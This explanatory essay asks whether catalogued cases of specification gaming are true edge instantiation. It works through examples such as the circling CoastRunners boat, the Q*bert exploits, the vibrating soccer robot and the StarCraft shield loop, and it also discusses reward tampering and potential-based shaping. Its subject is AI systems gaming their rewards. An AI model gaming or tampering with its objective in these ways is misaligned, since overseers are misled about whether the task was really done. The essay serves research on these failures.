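# Documented specification gaming: genuine edge instantiation or ordinary bugs

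## What is edge instantiation, and which catalogues are said to document it?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of a task without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Researchers have been collecting such cases in public catalogues since 2018.

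Edge instantiation is the more specific claim that, for almost any objective people write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme of the space of possible solutions, where it looks unnatural to the people who wrote the objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, proposed it as a problem to expect from systems that search far more widely than their designers can. If he is right, writing the objective more carefully will not remove the problem, because the highest-scoring solution to the new objective will also be strange. The catalogues appear to document cases of this.

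### Objectives, optimisers and proxies

An objective is a rule that scores each possible result, and an optimiser is a procedure that looks for results with high scores. Most of the catalogued cases come from two kinds of optimiser. In the first, reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts repeatedly in an environment and receives a number, the reward, in response. It adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate this with a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug nearer the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

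In evolutionary search, a program generates many candidate designs, scores each one with a "fitness function", copies the best with small random changes, and repeats the cycle for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot, for which the fitness function might measure how far the robot gets before it falls.

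Both methods need a number that a computer can calculate, and what people want can seldom be stated that way. Designers therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they want. For example, distance travelled before falling is a proxy for a good gait. It works well enough for comparing robots that walk, but it is of little use for judging a robot that has found another way to cover ground.

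### From perverse instantiation to edge instantiation

Perverse instantiation is the widest of the relevant terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an AI that meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions, for instance by paralysing people's facial muscles when the goal is to make them smile. In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner objects that "intention" is too vague to define the term. People run a search because they do not already have the answer, so in one sense they never intended the answer they get. In that sense, the term would also cover Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which astonished Go experts. The objection to the wording is fair, but it is much weaker once "did not foresee" is distinguished from "would not have wanted",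 a difference Wolf-Brenner himself suggests looking into.

An unforeseen maximum is a highest-scoring solution that the designer did not think of. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets the idea out semi-formally. A programmer has a utility function U, which she means to give to the AI, and her own standard of goodness V. She runs through the policies she can think of and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected U. It is good by V as well, so she concludes that maximising U is safe. The AI searches a larger set of policies, and that set contains an option π₀ which never crossed her mind:

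E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], while E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁].

The first inequality means that the strange option outscores the expected one. The second means that it is much worse by the programmer's own standards, which excludes Move 37, since that move helped AlphaGo win. Arbital's example comes from a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for how much better it became at compressing its sensory data. He expected this to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could score higher with a device that encrypts long regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

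Edge instantiation is the special case in which the unforeseen maximum is also extreme, with some quantity that the designers left free pushed as far as it will go. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration grew out of a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that a superintelligent machine could then take the result as its values. Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular smiley-faces. If the score counts smiling faces and nothing fixes the size of a face, the available matter yields more faces when each one is smaller, so the highest score comes from making the smallest faces that still qualify.

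Hibbard, in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this example drama, since even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. The example combines two faults, and he had a point about one of them. A recogniser that accepts a molecular smiley has made an error that a better recogniser would avoid. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, gave two replies. The first was that any set of training pictures is compatible with a huge number of concepts of a smile, including some that take in molecular ones. The second was that even a recogniser that agreed with Hibbard about every human face would leave a superintelligence free to wire a face into a permanent smile and start making copies. Only the second reply describes the maximum of an objective that works as written.

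The water cauldron is a cleaner case. In *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky gives a robot the task of filling a cauldron, with a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. If utility instead grew with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets would score higher than four, and the robot would predictably flood the workshop. The 1-or-0 utility removes the reward for extra water, but the robot cannot be certain of the outcome, so it maximises the probability of a full cauldron. Suppose that pouring four buckets and stopping gives a probability of 99.9 per cent, and that building a crew of helper machines to keep refilling the cauldron gives 99.99 per cent. The robot then builds the crew, taking excessive precautions instead of pouring excessive water. Banning it from moving more than 50 kilograms of material does not solve the problem if it can build small helpers that build further helpers.

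Both experiments are hypothetical and involve machines with nearly unlimited options, so a record of real systems doing something similar would be valuable evidence.

### Why free variables go to extremes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the general reason in a short comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

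A made-up greenhouse shows the mechanism. The grower scores a controller on kilograms of tomatoes per day and on nothing else. The controller sets the fertiliser dose, x, and the number of litres, y, that it draws each day from a well the whole village shares. The well can supply at most 1,000 litres. The yield is

kilograms = 100 − (x − 5)² + 0.01y.

The grower has thought about fertiliser and expects to use a dose of 5 with the usual 20 litres of water, for a yield of 100.2 kilograms. But each extra litre adds 0.01 kilograms, and the score has no penalty for using water. The maximum is therefore 110 kilograms, at x = 5 and y = 1,000, which is a moderate dose of fertiliser and all the water in the well. If the effect of water were a hundred times weaker, at 0.0001 kilograms per litre, the maximum would still be at 1,000 litres, although it would beat the grower's plan by less than 0.1 kilograms.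 The size of the effect changes how much the extreme adds to the yield, but not where the maximum is. With the weaker effect, an ideal maximiser would still use all 1,000 litres, while a crude search that stops within a kilogram of the best yield might never go near that amount.

Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because the best value is not always an extreme one. In the greenhouse example, if overwatering rots the roots, so that the water term becomes 0.1y − 0.0005y², the best amount is 100 litres. That is five times what the grower had in mind, so it is still unforeseen, but it is far from the end of the range.

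In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's point. Their model world has several attributes that a person values. Each attribute has a minimum, and all of them compete for limited resources. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a single state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one and so increase the proxy, which means it would not yet have settled.

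Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 for each and a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of only the first two ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for the others, a total of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted such a run, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

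The theorem assumes that everything competes for the same resources. If an ignored variable has no bearing on the score, nothing pushes it to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that the state the system settles into need not be bad, and they need a second theorem, with further conditions, to guarantee a loss.

Uncertainty complicates the picture, and writers disagree about the direction. *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's generalisation on the ground that extremes are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly. A greenhouse controller that has never drawn more than 50 litres cannot be sure that the pump will survive 1,000. That can hold a variable back, if a breakdown would cost enough tomatoes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that uncertainty can also create an extreme where the target itself is modest. Take a factory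 system whose utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets it makes. Its expected utility is

−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary production satisfies the second term. The first improves only as random variation shrinks, so the system gains from spare capacity and control over its suppliers, and there is no natural stopping point before variation reaches zero. The same reasoning applies to the cauldron. Neither essay reports on a real system, and the algebra alone doesn't show how often actual optimisers end up at such points.

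### Three catalogues

Lehman and colleagues compiled their 2018 paper by asking for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions, called the result a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors of the chosen stories co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Each story had to be surprising, meaning that the outcome differed significantly from what the experimenter expected. The collection therefore includes faulty fitness functions and software bugs, but also welcome discoveries and solutions that resemble living creatures. In one story, an evolved lens system met the formal specification and outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

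Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published a crowdsourced list in April 2018 with 30 entries, drawn largely from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and Lehman's group. Anyone may propose a case through an online form. Krakovna accepts cases that game a specification and rejects behaviour that is merely surprising or poor. By April 2020 the list had around 60 entries. An April 2024 mirror of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the latest from 2021. Fourteen of the 62 credit Lehman's collection, so adding up the sizes of the catalogues would count some cases more than once.

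Krakovna's rule requires more than surprise, but its "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward. A walking robot that exploits a bug in simulated physics therefore counts as gaming its specification, because the designers wrongly assumed that the physics was sound. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

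The newest catalogue, from August 2026, has 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman and Krakovna, present it as a sequel to the 2018 collection. They mostly leave out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, and prefer behaviour that turned up while people were working on something else. They also include successes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. A public repository accepts new submissions.

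Krakovna says she uses her list to persuade people that safety problems need general solutions, because 50 loopholes are harder to dismiss than one. A broad entry rule helps with that but makes the list weaker evidence for edge instantiation, since none of the three catalogues requires that the odd behaviour outscored the intended one, or that anything went to an extreme. The 62 entries in the mirror copy include a text generator that produced obscenities after a programming slip reversed the sign of its reward, but not the 20-metre lens, which closely resembles the example of the water in the greenhouse.

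## What must a case show to count as edge instantiation?

A catalogued case is evidence for edge instantiation only if the objective worked as written, the odd behaviour scored higher than the intended one, and something went to an extreme. Four questions can be used to check these conditions. They combine distinctions that earlier writers drew for other purposes, and no single author proposed them as a set.

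1. *Did the scoring compute what its author meant it to compute?* If the reward code, labels or test data did something else, the case is a scoring fault. If a trained reward model or a human judge got the result wrong, it is a learned-proxy error.
2. *Did the environment behave as its makers meant?* If the behaviour depends on a glitch or an unmodelled effect in the simulator, game or hardware, the case is an environment fault. Errors in a simulator that a program learned from data count as learned-proxy errors instead.
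3. *Did the behaviour outscore the intended one?* If nothing shows that it did, the case is an unproven maximum.
4. *Did the behaviour push a free variable to the end of its range?* If not, the case is an ordinary loophole. If it did, the case is an extreme maximum, and only this class documents edge instantiation.

A case can fail several questions, and it goes into the class of the first one it fails.

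In the question about scoring, "meant" refers to the calculation, not to what the designers hoped it would achieve. The Lego task passes because the program measured the height the designers asked for, even though that height did not imply a stacked block. If this mismatch counted as a scoring fault, so would every other case of specification gaming, and edge instantiation would be impossible by definition.

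### Earlier ways of sorting the cases

Lehman and colleagues separated faulty objectives from faulty environments in their 2018 collection of anecdotes. They put some under "misspecified fitness functions", where the experimenters had unknowingly asked for something other than what they wanted. They put others under "unintended debugging", where evolution exploited a bug in software or hardware. Karl Sims encountered both kinds when he evolved virtual creatures made of blocks. When he rewarded speed over land, creatures grew tall and fell over. When he rewarded swimming, some twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulated physics propelled them. He fixed the falling problem by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed, but he had to repair the physics to fix the twitching.

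The two headings sometimes overlap. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, although the fault lay in the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. That model supplied the fitness function, so it was both the scoring and the environment.

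*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. That process includes the human feedback, the observations, the code and the place in the machine that holds the reward. A better reward function can in principle stop gaming but not tampering, which bypasses it, so tampering may call for more secure software and hardware. The paper's example of tampering is Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues admit that such examples are somewhat contrived.

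Krakovna instead distinguishes gaming, which exploits the design of the reward function, from tampering, which exploits its implementation, including ordinary bugs. A boat-racing agent that circles to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race is gaming the design. An agent that gets reward by exploiting a bug in a video game is tampering, though Krakovna adds that this is very different from gaining control of the reward channel, of which she knew no real example when she wrote. Her "implementation" covers both scoring faults and environment faults. The two are worth separating because a mistake in the experimenter's reward code and a flaw in a physics engine provide different evidence about how hard it is to write a good objective.

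### The four Goodhart types

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They write G for the true goal and M for the metric used as its proxy.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus noise (M = G + noise), so choosing candidates with a high M also selects for high noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread and a mean of zero. A candidate with an M of 4 then has an expected G of only 2. A higher M still means a higher G on average, which is why *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is not really Goodhart's law, since the measure was imperfect before anyone selected on it and has not become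 worse.

In the **extremal** case, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two versions. In "model insufficiency", a simple formula fitted to ordinary data leaves out terms that are small there but large elsewhere. In a "change in regime", the formula is right for the ordinary range, but things work differently beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can handle.

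In the **causal** variant, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal. The simplest version is metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes test scores, so that the scores rise though nobody has learned anything.

In an adversarial case, another agent with a different goal exploits the choice of metric. For example, in a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

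The adversarial type is little help in sorting the catalogues. Manheim and Garrabrant include in it cases where a regulator gives an agent the metric as an incentive and the agent's own optimisation then causes an extremal failure. A program trained on a proxy fits that description if we treat it as an agent with a goal, but it fits the plain extremal type if we treat it as a search procedure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also finds the adversarial type too broad, and suggests sorting the entries on Krakovna's list into the four types as a simple project.

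### The ladder of specifications

In 2019 Krakovna and Ramana Kumar matched the Goodhart types to kinds of safety problem, placing specification gaming under extremal Goodhart and tampering under causal Goodhart. To do this, they added two descriptions of an agent's objective to an existing scheme of three (ideal, design and revealed). The five descriptions form a sequence, and a problem can arise wherever one differs from the next.

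| Specification | What it is | What can go wrong before the next rung | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A perfect description of what the designer wants | The chosen formalism cannot express it exactly | Regressional |
| Model | The best proxy that the formalism allows | The designer writes a worse proxy, which leads to specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design | The objective as the designer states it | The code or environment has flaws that the agent can use to tamper with its reward | Causal |
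| Implementation | The code that actually runs, for both agent and environment | The agent learns something else, or explores unsafely | No single type |
| Revealed | The objective that an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour | | |

In the greenhouse example, the ideal specification covers everything the grower cares about, including a well the village can keep using. The model specification might be kilograms of tomatoes minus a suitable penalty for water use. The grower's design specification is kilograms of tomatoes alone, and the controller that takes all 1,000 litres exploits the gap between the model and design specifications. If the grower had included the penalty but a programmer had typed a plus sign instead of a minus, the gap would be between the design and the implementation.

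Krakovna and Kumar also distinguish specification gaming from side effects in terms of maxima. In specification gaming, the intended solution is only a local maximum of the proxy. Small changes to it lower the score, but a more distant solution scores higher. In a side-effect problem, the intended solution is one of many global maxima, because the proxy omits some variable. If the proxy omits a vase, for example, a robot gets the same score whether or not it breaks the vase. Because breaking it does not outscore the intended behaviour, a pure side effect does not count as edge instantiation.

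In a hypothetical case of tampering, an agent in a small test world earns reward by delivering diamonds. If the agent changes the reward function to reward rocks as well, its reward rises without it delivering more diamonds. This is metric manipulation in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

Krakovna and Kumar have several doubts about the ladder. They are unsure whether the model specification is the right border between regressional and extremal effects, since a badly chosen formalism can be systematically wrong and so produce extremal effects too. They cannot find one place for adversarial Goodhart, because an adversary can exploit any gap between what the designer wants and what runs. They first put mesa-optimisation, in which a trained system searches for solutions according to its own goal, between design and implementation. They later moved it to the gap between implementation and revealed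 behaviour, because it can arise even when the code matches the ideal.

The ladder is also limited as a test for edge instantiation because "extremal" in Goodhart's sense can mean either an extreme value of the proxy or a state outside the familiar region. Edge instantiation requires a free variable at the end of its range. Krakovna and Kumar count the circling boat as extremal, but going in circles is not the end of any range. Classifying a case as extremal Goodhart therefore doesn't establish that a variable is at an extreme.

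### Outscoring the intended behaviour

The comparison of scores comes from Arbital's first inequality. Strictly, an unforeseen maximum must score higher than every alternative. Hardly anyone can check that for a real system, so the test requires only that the odd behaviour score higher than the intended one.

Strange behavior may not be edge instantiation, because training does not always find high scores. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used evolution to train programs on eight Atari games, including the submarine game Seaquest. In most runs the submarine dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died because the program had not learned to monitor the oxygen supply. This behavior was a local optimum: it scored much better than random play, and the search had trouble finding anything better.

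*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes a similar problem with an agent that had to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the attempt without a penalty, whereas staying risked a lot of negative reward. The agent learned to leave at once with zero reward. Success would have earned more reward but was too hard to reach. The essay contrasts this kind of fault, in which the incentives along the way are bad, with an unforeseen maximum.

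An agent can also behave strangely even when its reward is correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call one form of this goal misgeneralisation, in which the system's skills carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as its designers wanted. Such an agent may be very competent at something that earns it no reward. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily mistake it for specification gaming.

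### What counts as an extreme

*Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) distinguishes its claim from ambiguity. Many things count as smiling faces, and one picked at random might surprise the people who asked for them. The molecular smileys result instead from a score that favours the smallest size. A case therefore passes the test for extremes only if one can name the variable and say which end of its range it reached.

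A case must show that a variable ended up somewhere the intended behaviour would not have taken it, like the water in Yudkowsky's cauldron, which should have stopped at the brim. A high score is not enough, since any successful optimiser has one. Repeating an action that earns points is not enough either, because an agent that plays as intended will usually do that too until time runs out.

A single entry, even one that clearly passes the test, cannot establish Yudkowsky's further claim that the problem persists after repairs. That would require a series of repairs to the same objective, with a new extreme solution appearing after each one.

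### Two exploits in Q\*bert

Two entries on Krakovna's list come from the same experiment on the game Q\*bert. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours, while being chased by a snake called Coily. A round ends when every cube has the right colour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters to play the Atari 2600 version. In each cycle, 798 randomly altered copies of the network played the game, and a weighted average of the best 50 became the starting point for the next cycle. The fitness function was the game's score. A game could last up to 25,000 decisions, and it continued after a lost life because the researchers wanted to allow strategies that spanned several lives.

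In one solution, the program gathers some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until Coily is right next to Q\*bert, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, Q\*bert returns, and the program does it again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that Q\*bert loses a life each time but that the kill earns enough points for a new one. *Specification Gaming Examples* repeats this explanation.

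The claim that the program earns extra lives with points is almost certainly wrong. According to the game's manual, Parker Brothers' *Q-bert* (1983), luring Coily off the pyramid earns 500 points, but extra lives come only from completing rounds. The player gets one after the first five rounds and another after every four from then on, so a program that has stopped completing rounds cannot earn any. The manual also says that a player can get rid of Coily only by escaping on a flying disc, and that a jump into empty space should cost a life. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, call the exploit a known bug in which the game does not count the jump as a lost life. In a thread started by mckafka99 (2018) on a forum for Atari players, one player described the same trick and wrote that "your death won't count against you".

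The scoring passes because the researchers meant to use the game's score and did. The environment fails because the game should have taken a life and did not, which makes the case an environment fault. Even without the bug, it would be a poor example of edge instantiation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report no score for the loop. Parker Brothers list a bonus of 3,100 points for each completed round, which is more than six kills are worth, so a player who could keep completing rounds might well do better. The only variable that goes to an extreme is the number of repetitions. If the original explanation had been right and the game had worked as its makers intended, the case would have belonged with the unproven maxima.

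In the other solution, the program completes the first round normally and then jumps from cube to cube, apparently at random. The platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out, but the game does not move on to the second round. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and the game's counter, which stops at 99,999, rolled over many times.

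The trick was unreliable. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, it scored low in 22 games. The best of their three long training runs on Q\*bert averaged 263,242 points, about what eight games near a million and 22 low ones would average. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

The researchers did not know why it happened. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that it "certainly doesn't look right", though he did not know the console version's code. Players on the forum first wondered whether the bug was in the software that imitates the console. One of them reproduced it on a real console by copying the program's moves, pausing for a split second at the end of the level and moving again. Another remembered triggering the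 same bug years earlier by moving the joystick while the game was adding the end-of-level bonus, but had not noticed the extra points. Nobody in the discussion found the cause in the code.

The scoring is harder to judge here because the game itself awarded points it should not have. But the researchers' own scoring passed on the game's score, as they intended. The error was the game's failure to start the next round, so this too is an environment fault. One could argue, though, that every such glitch is a failure to describe the world at the right level of abstraction, or that how a case is classified should depend on which part one would fix.

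The bug easily passes the comparison of scores. Even its average, including all failed attempts, is more than ten times the earlier record. The bug's scores also show that the cliff loop was nowhere near the maximum. To reach a million points at 500 per kill, the program would have needed 2,000 kills in 25,000 decisions, or one every 12 or 13 decisions. That leaves less than a second of play per kill, and each new Coily has to roll down the pyramid as a ball before it hatches.

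Yet the bug does not meet the criterion about extremes. The program gets its enormous score by making ordinary jumps between ordinary cubes, and no quantity that the designers left unconstrained reaches an extreme value.

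## Which cases are extreme maxima of an objective that worked as written?

In twelve of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, something grows very large or repeats without end, so they can look like extreme maxima at first. Only one of the twelve, a creature that flips over on a long pole, passes all four questions on good evidence. Four others may pass, and seven fail, including the boat race. The table adds two cases from other catalogues, of which the thick lens passes and a team of StarCraft agents does not.

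| Case | What earned the score | What grew or repeated | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick lens | Optical performance | Thickness of one lens | Extreme maximum |
| Pole vaulting | Height of the block that started lowest | Length of the body | Extreme maximum |
| Falling creatures | Average speed over the ground | Height of the body | Extreme maximum, doubtful |
| Long legs | Reaching the goal | Length of the legs | Extreme maximum, doubtful |
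| Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Touches per second | Extreme maximum, doubtful |
| Eurisko's fleet | Winning battles | Number of ships | Extreme maximum, doubtful |
| Boat race | Game points | Circuits of a lagoon | Ordinary loophole |
| StarCraft shields | Damage, kills and victory | Rounds of damage and recovery | Ordinary loophole |
| Pinball | Game points | Passes over one switch | Ordinary loophole, doubtful |
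| Bicycle | Riding towards the goal | Circles | Unproven maximum |
| Pancake | Time off the ground | Height of the throw | Unproven maximum |
| Tetris | Not losing | Length of a pause | Unproven maximum |
| Q\*bert cliff | Game points | Kills | Environment fault |
| Indolent cannibals | No explicit score | Children born and eaten | Environment fault, doubtful |

### The boat race

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent on the score.

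The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but its average score was 20 per cent above that of human players. OpenAI reports that nobody could score as much by completing the course normally.

The case passes the first three questions. The researchers meant to use the game's score and did, nothing in their account suggests a glitch, and the loop outscored a normal finish.

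An invented race shows when a loop like this pays. Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 100 points each and a bonus of 1,000 for finishing. A boat needs 100 seconds to complete it, for 4,000 points, and the run stops after 300 seconds. There are three more targets in a lagoon just off the course. A boat can get there in 20 seconds, hitting six ordinary targets on the way, and each circuit of the lagoon then takes 10 seconds and earns 300 points. By the end the boat has made 28 circuits and has

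600 + 28 × 300 = 9,000 points.

The looping boat collects about 30 points per second, so it overtakes the finisher after roughly 133 seconds. If the run stopped after two minutes, finishing would score higher. Finishing would also score higher if the lagoon targets took 50 seconds to reappear, because the looping boat would then have time for only five circuits and would end with 2,100 points. Dharna and colleagues argue that in the real game, too, the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been different or there had been no lagoon, so one has to study the environment together with the reward.

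Even in the invented race, the endless loop is not the maximum, because a boat that makes 20 circuits and leaves with 80 seconds remaining can still hit the other 24 targets and collect the bonus, for a total of 10,000. Nobody has shown that the CoastRunners loop is the global maximum either. OpenAI compared it with human players and with normal finishes, but not with a longer circuit through more targets or with looping first and then finishing the race.

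The boat race is an ordinary loophole, though a borderline one, because nothing about the boat, the circle or the targets is unusually large or small. The finishing time is arguably extreme, since a racer wants to finish quickly and the looping boat never finishes. But if that counted as edge instantiation, so would every case where an agent abandons a task for a higher reward, and the term would mean little more than specification gaming.

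### Why loops pay, and how to stop them

Loops are a familiar problem in reward shaping, which adds small rewards for steps towards a goal that an agent would seldom reach by chance. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. According to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. (*Specification Gaming Examples* places the circles around the goal.)

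Randløv and Alstrøm say that their reward function rewarded the bicycle's circling, but not that circling earned more reward than reaching the goal. A circle of that size is also not an extreme, so the bicycle case has not been shown to be a maximum.

Klassen gives a small example in which the loop clearly scores more than going straight to the goal. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, so a step forward now earns 2 points, a step back still loses 1, and a round trip gains 1. Going straight to the goal from the far end earns 106 points. An agent that shuttles between two positions exceeds that after 107 round trips.

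Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. The agent multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step it has to wait. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still brings a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings a penalty of 3. A round trip totals (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without shaping.

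The same cancellation happens around any loop. Suppose an agent goes from state A to B to C and back to A. With γ equal to 1, the bonuses are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A longer loop only adds more pairs that cancel.

With γ below 1, the cancellation around a single loop is not exact. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the general sum over T steps:

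Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent is back where it started after L steps, the bonuses leave a remainder of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). In the paper's navigation task, that is at most about 0.06 for a six-step loop with γ at 0.99, which does not make looping worthwhile. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps round a loop may well earn a bonus, but over a whole run the bonuses add up to the same amount for every policy. If the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the run length T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

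If a bonus rewards progress without penalizing retreat, an agent can collect it repeatedly by going back and forth. In the same navigation task, each round trip between two neighbouring cells would earn at most about 0.118. Repeated forever, this has a discounted value of about 2.0, although the potential rises by only 1 over the whole trip from start to goal.

Ng and colleagues proved that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. Parr (2024) points out in *Shaping* that any other shaping bonus changes the best policy in at least one environment. Designers who use potential-based bonuses can therefore prevent this whole class of loops without foreseeing each one.

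However, the theorem preserves only the objective the designer started with, whether or not it is a good one. The points in CoastRunners were the agent's entire objective, so there was no better objective to preserve. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used potential-based shaping to help a simulated cleaning robot find dirt. The underlying reward counted the cells that a cheap sensor did not detect as dirty. The trained robot put rugs over two patches of dirt and took none to the bin.

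### Other cases of repetition

*Specification Gaming Examples* describes a soccer robot that received a shaping reward for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible. Parr explains that the accumulated reward for touching outweighed the reward for scoring, so the robot never tried to score.

The soccer robot differs from the boat race because an identifiable variable, touches per second, went to an extreme. Good soccer involves touching the ball, but not as often as the robot's body allows. Vibrating scores higher than playing soccer only if a goal is worth less than the touches a robot could make in the time it takes to score one. Parr gives no figures for either, so the soccer robot is a doubtful example of an extreme maximum. A potential that was higher when the robot had the ball would have removed the incentive to vibrate, because losing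 contact would have subtracted as much reward as regaining it added.

The StarCraft agents exploited a similar gap. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The aim is to win as many battles as possible. By default, agents earn reward for damaging and killing enemy units, plus a bonus for victory. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the project, told Dharna and colleagues that agents facing these units passed up chances to kill them and instead repeatedly let their shields recover and damaged them again.

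If a unit has 40 points of shield, shooting the shield away earns the agents 40 points of reward. They lose nothing when it recovers, so ten rounds earn 400. If the potential were minus the enemy's remaining health and shields, each recovery would take back the 40 points. Samvelyan says, without giving figures, that the behaviour maximised the agents' reward, which is enough to pass the comparison of scores. Only the number of rounds went to an extreme, so this is an ordinary loophole. After the researchers closed it, the agents found a way to break the simulator instead.

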